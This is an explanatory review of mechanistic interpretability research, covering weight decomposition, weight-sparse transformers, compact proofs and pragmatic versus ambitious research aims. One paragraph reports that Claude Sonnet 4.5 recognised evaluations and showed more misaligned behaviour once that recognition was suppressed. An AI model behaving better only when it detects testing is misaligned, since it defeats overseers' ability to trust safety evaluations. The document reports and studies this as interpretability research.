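Reducing the unimportant pieces at random did less harm than switching them all off, so together they still contribute something. The decomposition also fails under a long enough search for damaging combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's, on a scale where deleting every weight matrix gives about 67. The distance was 0.8 after 20 steps of searching, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320. They don't think a good decomposition has to withstand every such search, but they describe theirs as clearly not robust at 160 steps.

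VPD reached a lower loss than transcoders for a given number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although VPD did better when researchers tested it on an objective it hadn't been trained on. VPD can also split up attention layers, where its parts usually span several heads. The researchers used it to edit how the model predicts emoticons.

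### Whether mechanisms add

All three methods assume that a network's weights are a sum of mechanisms, each of which works when the others are off. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the guide to activation patching, has questioned this assumption. One of his examples uses three overlapping directions, like those for cat, car and boat in the two-neuron layer.

Suppose a weight matrix multiplies both activations by 5, so it turns "cat", (1, 0), into (5, 0). It seems natural to divide the matrix into three mechanisms that each read one feature and write it back five times as strong. Given "cat", they produce:

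- **The cat mechanism:** (5, 0).
- **The car mechanism:** −0.5 × 5 × (−0.5, 0.87), or about (1.25, −2.17).
- **The boat mechanism:** −0.5 × 5 × (−0.5, −0.87), or about (1.25, 2.17).

The total is (7.5, 0) instead of (5, 0), because the car and boat mechanisms also react to "cat". Shrinking all three by a third corrects the total, but then the cat mechanism alone produces only (3.33, 0). APD would treat the whole matrix as one mechanism, and Heimersheim agrees that this is sensible here. The matrix has only four numbers, so describing a separate mechanism for every feature would take longer than describing the matrix itself.

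Neurons raise a harder problem, because a neuron's response to one input depends on the others. In the exclusive-or network, h₂ is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Removing the weight on x₂ also stops the neuron from responding to x₁. A defender could count this neuron as a single mechanism that detects when both inputs are on. But if neurons in a large network each take part in many tasks, joining everything that shares a neuron could produce one enormous mechanism.

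Heimersheim points out that the assumption that the parts add up holds in the early toy examples because each neuron belongs to only one component. Some theoretical designs for computing in superposition also satisfy it, but he knows of no trained model that works like those designs and is unsure whether the assumption holds in general. A weaker requirement is that each combination of mechanisms has some setting of the weights, even if those settings don't add up. The VPD results suggest that a real language model's weights can be split approximately into a sum, since the model still predicts text reasonably well when the pieces are randomly reduced, but they don't establish that the pieces are independent mechanisms.

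### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled instead of untangling a finished one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

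They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a piece of text in a program should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a chosen loss while holding everything else at its average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

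The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, including the 9 that this circuit uses, so they probably have other roles too. Only some of the circuit's nodes kept exactly the same meaning across the training distribution.

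Gao and colleagues checked that their circuits were sufficient for the tasks and that deleting them from the full model severely damaged performance. They acknowledge that fixing activations at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. As a partial remedy, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between their activations. When they changed the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the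 dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a second task had a weaker effect.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. This is good evidence that training can make the parts clearer. But clear parts can still combine in unexpected ways, as Nanda objected about neurons, so the circuits need to be tested separately.

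### Guarantees from explanations

A proof of accuracy is a stricter test of an explanation than replacement, because it must account for the worst case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studies 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, they are right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs.

The models use a simple mechanism. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next lower integer, then copies what it attends to. Given 39, 39, 39 and 40, it puts about 53% of its attention on 40, so 40 scores slightly higher than 39. The researchers turned this explanation into proofs of different lengths, measured by the computation needed to check them.

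| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Analyse the model's pathways separately, and check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, with a cruder way of bounding small variations | 2 million | 34.9% |

An ordinary ablation makes the explanation look much better than this. When the researchers deleted the part of the attention calculation that depends on the order of the numbers, accuracy stayed at about 99.9%.

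The main pattern in the attention calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so keeping only that pattern gives a very good approximation. But the calculation is a product of several matrices. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up.

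*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using these proofs to grade mechanistic explanations, because a proof measures accuracy and simplicity together. So far, the method has been difficult even on a model with one attention head, so it is hard to see how it would work on a large one. A weak guarantee means that nobody has explained why the leftovers don't matter, but the explanation may still be right about typical inputs.

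### Pragmatic and ambitious aims

Interpretability can be useful even if the parts don't add up to the whole. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes much of the team's 2024 work on sparse autoencoders as a tactical mistake. The team had measured progress by how accurately and sparsely the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it couldn't say what a smaller error would allow anyone to do.

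The team learned more from practical tests. Classifiers built from a few dictionary features mostly did no better than others on unfamiliar kinds of data, although the team had expected them to. Dictionaries also worked poorly for unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. The team now recommends choosing a measurable task that stands in for a real safety goal, and trying simple methods first.

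The main example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. According to Nanda, this simple technique worked better than more complex ones.

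The experiment needed only one direction with a reliable effect, not a list of everything else in the model, so its success is weak evidence about whether the parts add up. The classifiers' failures are more relevant. If dictionary features were the variables that models use to handle new situations, classifiers built from them should have had an advantage on new data.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, by one of the researchers behind the weight-sparse models, defends the original goal. It argues that the field keeps finding simpler and more faithful circuits, and that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. A commenter on the DeepMind post argues that great discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would make possible.

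*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built. That is a good reason to expect better experiments, but a weaker one to expect short explanations. Gao and colleagues themselves accept that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that cannot be described simply.

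The pragmatic approach seems better for problems developers face now, where one reliable intervention may be enough. It can't replace the ambitious approach when the aim is to rule something out, because a useful direction gives no information about parts nobody has examined.

### Predicting mistakes from the parts

If a description captures how a network works, someone should be able to use it to predict what the network will do in a new context, including where it will fail. One of Gao and colleagues' circuits passed a small test of this kind. It decides whether to close a list in Python with one bracket or, if the list is inside another list, with two. It works in three steps:

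1. A detector responds to each opening bracket.
2. An attention head averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far.
3. A second attention head acts as a threshold, and calls for two closing brackets if the average is high enough.

Because this circuit averages the open brackets instead of counting them, the researchers predicted that it would make two kinds of mistake. Unmatched brackets in a comment before the list should raise the average and make a simple list look nested. A very long nested list should lower the average, since two opening brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02. Both predictions were correct. The long lists caused errors in the full model as well as the isolated circuit, and also in dense models of similar ability.

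This is better evidence than a low replacement error, because the description led to correct predictions about inputs that weren't used to find the circuit. The label "tracks how deeply lists are nested" would have led to the wrong predictions, because the network's mistakes followed from how the parts combine.

Predictions about Claude have been less precise. Ameisen and colleagues found that Claude added 36 and 59 using one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, Claude answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which digit would change, but not always what it would change to. In most of their experiments, they tried interventions at several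 layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier for a prediction to succeed.

In a stricter test, researchers would settle on a final description before giving it to a person or AI agent who can't run the model. The person or agent would use only the parts and their connections to predict the model's answers to new prompts and the effects of new interventions. The researchers would report every prediction, including those for prompts whose graphs made no sense. Guessing that the model will answer correctly would be right on many prompts, so the test should concentrate on prompts where the description predicts a mistake.
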